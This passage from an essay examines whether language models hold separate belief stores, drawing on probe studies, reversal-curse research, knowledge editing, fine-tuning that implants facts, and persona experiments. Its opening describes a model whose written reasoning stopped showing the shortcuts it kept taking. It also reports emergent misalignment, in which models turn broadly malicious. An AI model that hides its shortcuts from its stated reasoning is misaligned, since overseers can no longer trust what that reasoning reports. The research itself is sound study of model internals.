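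Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts. But the training had put pressure directly on what the model wrote, so it would be a mistake to infer that it had separate beliefs about the task for writing and for acting. The model may still have registered that it was taking a shortcut and left this out of its reasoning, or it may have stopped registering it and taken the shortcut out of something like habit. Both would produce the same text and solutions, so distinguishing them would require evidence from inside the model.

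## Looking for separate stores inside language models

Researchers mostly have to infer what a person has stored from what that person says and does. They can't, for example, replay Nora's afternoon in the park with one of her memories altered. With a language model, they can record the numbers the network computes while it reads a question, change some of them, and run the same question again to see whether the answer changes.

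Researchers can change a model's weights or its activations. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They contain whatever the model has permanently learned, so changing them affects every later conversation. The activations are the numbers the model computes from the weights and the text it is given, so changing them affects at most the current conversation.

Researchers interpret activations by training a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict something from the activations alone. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without being given a description of the rules or the board. Probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

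A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that researchers can test for use by altering the model's activations. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from one model, it got worse at matching verbs to subjects, so it had probably been relying on that information. The same method could in principle show whether two answers depend on one stored fact or on two.

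### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues describe a failure very like Jack's one-way memory of his neighbour. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time. When they took the resulting 1,573 pairs of parent and child, named the parent and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. Because OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, the researchers also tested Llama-1 models, which had no such training. These too were much better at naming the parent than the child.

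Far more people write about Tom Cruise than about his mother, which could also explain the difference. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented celebrities. GPT-4 generated names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. They trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When a prompt gave the description first, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

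The usual summary, that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", is shorthand. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a sentence isn't always a valid inference. A fair test has to use the correct inverse. For "lions are more dangerous than cats", that is "cats are less dangerous than lions", not "cats are more dangerous than lions".

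Models seem to fail on reversed questions because they are trained to predict text from left to right, not because they misunderstand inverses. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated these two explanations in a controlled experiment and supported the first. Training on facts in both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) suggests how this might happen. While a model learns to predict B after reading A, B isn't yet in the text, so training changes how the model processes A but not how it processes B. If that is right, the weights resemble Elga and Rayo's ordinary phone book, which is sorted to answer only one of the two questions.

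*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures instead that a model represents the same thing differently when reading about it than when predicting it. That would be more like having two mental files on one person.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what changes inside a model when training enables it to answer questions that reverse a fact it has learned. They taught models most facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible, but showed them the test facts only in the forward direction. Ordinary training left accuracy on the reverse questions near 0%. Two other training methods did better. In one, the model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In the other, a left-to-right model reads the sentence with a word hidden and then has to produce the complete sentence.

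| Test facts | Filling in hidden words | Left to right, after a copy with a gap | Same methods, but never hiding the first item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column explains much of the improvement. Hiding "Daphne Barrington" in a sentence about her film trains the model to get from the film to the name. Models without this training couldn't do it, however many other facts they had been trained on in both directions.

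Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations that produce a model's answer to the forward question with those that produce its answer to the reverse question. Averaged over 20 facts, the two sets were far apart. The researchers also subtracted one set from the other and trained a probe to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. If models used a standard operation to reverse a fact, the probe should have detected it. For the left-to-right models, the probe did no better than chance at telling a reversal from a switch to an unrelated fact. For the models that fill in hidden words, it mostly failed to tell a reversal from a switch to another fact about the same subject. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store each direction as a separate entry, though they allow that a more complicated operation might connect the two.

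This is some of the better evidence for anything like Bendaña and Mandelbaum's duplicate beliefs, but it doesn't show isolated stores. We would expect some distance between the activations, because the model is about to produce a different word in each case. Both entries are also in the same weights, and the form of the question may just select one of them, as a cue does in a person's memory. The original curse looks like a simpler case of limited retrieval, since the model has learned the fact but can retrieve it in only one direction. To establish isolation, researchers would have to revise the forward fact and find that the reverse answer stayed the same.

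### Changing one stored fact

Researchers who edit models come close to running that experiment. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, used a procedure that we can illustrate with a model that wrongly denies that a viper is a vertebrate:

1. A second network receives the claim, the model's answer and the answer the researchers want. It has been through training of its own in making such corrections.
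2. It calculates a small change to the model's weights, and may repeat this several times.
3. The researchers check that the model now accepts the claim.
4. They test a paraphrase ("Vipers are vertebrates"), a consequence ("A viper has a brain"), a similar but independent claim ("A viper is venomous") and an unrelated one ("Chile is a country").

A good edit carries over to the paraphrase and the consequence and leaves the other two answers unchanged. If the model stored a separate copy of the fact for each wording, an edit could correct one copy and miss the rest, much as Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect when someone revises a single fragment.

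The models had only about 100 million parameters, or weights, which is tiny by today's standards. They scored under 70% on giving the same answer to paraphrases, and were also unreliable about the consequences of their beliefs. Hase and colleagues found that edits worked much less well when they made several in a row. They also changed each belief in turn and recorded which others changed with it. Many of the connections made no sense, and a few beliefs influenced a large fraction of the rest. Answers that were already wrong were the most likely to change.

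The inconsistent paraphrases fit the idea of duplicates, but the nonsensical connections count against isolation, because changing an isolated store shouldn't disturb unrelated beliefs. The nonsensical connections also count against the web model, which predicts that changes follow logical connections. An unchanged answer about the viper's brain wouldn't show that there is a second copy of the belief about vertebrates, because the language model may have learned the two facts separately and never inferred either from the other. An outside program made the change by adjusting weights, so if the change didn't spread, the program may be the cause.

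Later researchers have implanted facts by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Slocum and colleagues found in 2025 that implanted facts can behave much like genuine knowledge but remain brittle if they contradict basic knowledge of the world, according to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026).

Sturgeon and colleagues adapted two of Slocum's tests. In one, they put a false claim in the model's mouth and objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. They tried several kinds of fine-tuning on Llama 3.3 70B:

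- After 300 examples of answering as a historical character, the model defended claims the character would have believed 14.2% of the time, and reasoned from them 34.5% of the time.
- After a more thorough method that also trains the model on the character's outlook and descriptions of itself, the figures were 62.3% and 70.1%.
- Some models become broadly malicious after training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as harmful medical advice, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model of this sort defended false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time.

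The comparison is rough because the last of these models had different claims to defend. But all three began as the same network, so how far a falsehood spread depended heavily on the training. That is hard to explain if the boundaries between stores are fixed.

### When internal readings and answers disagree

Sturgeon and colleagues also asked whether a model that plays Charles Darwin represents Darwin's mistakes as true. They trained a probe on activations from 800 true and 800 false statements, and scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. For each of 15 characters, they wrote 120 false claims that the character would probably have accepted, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. Then they put the model in character, showed it each claim and recorded the probe's score at the last word.

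Fine-tuning on the 300 examples made the model identify itself as the character 98.4% of the time, but raised the readings for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. Claims that were true both then and now scored 0.86. The more thorough character training raised the readings for the character's false beliefs by 0.124. Emergent misalignment raised readings by 0.28 for false claims about historical atrocities and the people responsible.

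Playing a role did have some effect on the readings. They fell less for false claims the character would have accepted than for false claims on the same topics that he would have rejected. This happened with all 15 characters, both when a prompt assigned the role and after the fine-tuning.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions followed by each possible answer, and trained a probe to tell from the activations whether the answer was correct. Then they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The probe then scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones, and the model's own accuracy fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

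The probe may have been tracking which answer was appropriate, which is usually also the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe that also had to work on opposite day. They tested it after replaying a conversation in which a model makes extravagant claims about chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, and the probe's readings for those questions flipped too, while its readings for general science questions hardly changed. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth depending on which side the model was taking. A science fiction story had much less effect.

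The readings stayed fairly stable while the model played Darwin, but changed with the conversation in Lampinen's experiments. The two studies used different models, topics and methods. Lampinen's team took readings at the model's own answer, while Sturgeon's team took them from claims in the user's message. Sturgeon's team got similar results, though, when they moved the claims into the model's turn. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) distinguish shallow roles, such as Darwin, from personas, a few stable characters that models tend to settle into. The helpful assistant is one, and there is some evidence of another that claims to be conscious. A conversation might therefore change the readings more if it shifts the persona. This explanation works less well for the argument between two copies, where the readings reversed from one message to the next.

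Neither experiment shows a second store. If a model says the aether exists while the probe gives a low reading, it may be using a single body of information about light to work out what Darwin would say. The spy who posed as a Canadian for twenty years didn't need a second set of beliefs about his nationality either. When the readings flip with the answers, the model may have changed what it represents as true, or the probe may have stopped measuring truth. Opposite day suggests that the second possibility is serious. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probe might track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

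Another difficulty is that training can change the activations a probe relies on. After Llama became emergently misaligned, the direction separating true from false in its activations had turned by about 55 degrees. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model, and checked that the original probe gave equal or larger increases for the misaligned models.

### Do probes need behavioural tests?

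Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal methods like these are too fragile to identify beliefs without extensive behavioural tests. Researchers often list the features of a belief (it is usually true, fits with other beliefs, appears across topics and guides action), then look for an internal state that has them. Friedman and Duede think the results depend too much on the researchers' choices. For example, one early truth probe failed on sentences containing "not", and probes of Othello-GPT gave very different results when researchers labelled the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

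Their main worry is that too many hypotheses fit the same reading. A state that a model merely accepts for some purpose could influence its output, cohere with other states and appear across subjects, as a belief does. We tell belief from acceptance in people by changing the evidence or the stakes and watching what they do. Friedman and Duede make the same point about fragmentation, citing Elga and Rayo. If each context might bring out a different belief, a probe trained on a list of true and false sentences can't show how the beliefs vary.

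Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they say that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They want researchers to study first how a model's behaviour changes with the prompt, the conversation so far, the available tools and the training, and only then look inside the model.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about internal evidence. They argue that language models have robust internal representations because the models' internal states meet the conditions set by the main philosophical theories of representation. The states carry information about the world, affect what the model does and support familiar patterns of reasoning. Their structure mirrors what they represent, and training selected them in a way that resembles evolution. But Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have stable enough dispositions to act to count as having beliefs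 and desires, so the two sides disagree less than the papers' titles suggest.

Friedman and Duede seem right about probes on their own, but behaviour can be just as ambiguous. The thorough character training and emergent misalignment looked similar in Sturgeon's behavioural tests, and only the internal readings suggested that one had gone deeper. To look for separate stores, researchers could combine the methods by finding the state that a model uses to answer one kind of question about a fact, changing it, and seeing whether the model's answers to other kinds of question change too. A change in those answers would show that they share a source with the first, but if the answers stayed the same, the researchers would still have to check that they hadn't changed the state after the routes to the different answers divide.

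### Who holds the belief?

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a small example in which it stops making sense to speak of what "the model" believes. The example is an imaginary encyclopedia with three kinds of author in equal numbers. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has one author, who writes only what they believe.

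Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 such articles without saying who wrote them. Of the articles it produced, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the kind who believes everything. After five items, a probe could identify the kind of author from the model's state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the model in the average state for the first kind of author, 89% of what it wrote matched that author.

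The model's articles contradict one another, but many are internally consistent. Andreas concludes that the model as a whole has no beliefs about its little world, and that only the authors it imitates have beliefs. We can predict the model's next sentence well by describing what it treats as true when imitating a given author. Nobody built a separate store for each author, and though training might have created such stores, the experiment gives no reason to think it did.

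Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe today's chatbots in a similar way. Models learn to simulate many characters from text, and later training selects and refines one, the Assistant, which is roughly like a character in a story. Jonathan Birch thinks these characters are only the user's projections and have no mental states. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, ask whether such characters might really have beliefs.

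In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to the systems we talk to, a term that leaves open whether they are beliefs in the full sense. He favours the view that their holder is a virtual entity tied to the thread of a single conversation. He rejects the trained network as the holder because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different conversations. He also rejects a piece of hardware, because one conversation can move between data centres and one chip can serve many conversations.

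Beckmann and Butlin object that a thread can pass from one model to another. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before starting the next line. If a different model took over after the first two words of that line, it would receive the text but not this plan, and might end the line with "habit". They therefore prefer to count one believer for each model's part in a conversation. They also take seriously two views on which a believer is a persona, either within one conversation or across all of a model's conversations.

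Whether contradictory answers amount to inconsistency depends on which view we take:

| Who holds the belief | Same persona, two conversations | One conversation, before and after the persona changes | Same persona, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained network | One inconsistent believer | One believer | One believer |
| One model in one conversation | Two believers who disagree | One believer | One believer |
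| One persona in one conversation | Two believers who disagree | Two believers who disagree | One believer |
| One persona across conversations | One inconsistent believer | Two believers who disagree | One believer |

A single believer may also have changed its mind within a conversation. We could explain away any contradiction by counting another believer, just as we could fit any behaviour by adding rows to an access table. Beckmann and Butlin have some evidence that the number of personas is limited. In a study of Gemma 2 27B playing 275 characters, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation in its activations across the characters. They acknowledge that this is one study of fairly small models.

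Treating a language model as several believers doesn't explain the reversal curse, because the same persona in the same conversation can name Tom Cruise's mother and then fail to name her son.

A model can also change persona without changing store. It reuses stored activations from earlier in the conversation to generate each new word, so what it computed under one persona remains available under the next. Beckmann and Butlin tested this on Qwen 3 32B, in a conversation that had led it to describe itself as conscious. Asked ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they shifted only the stored activations from its own earlier messages towards the assistant persona, leaving the text unchanged, it called itself a "language model" all ten times.
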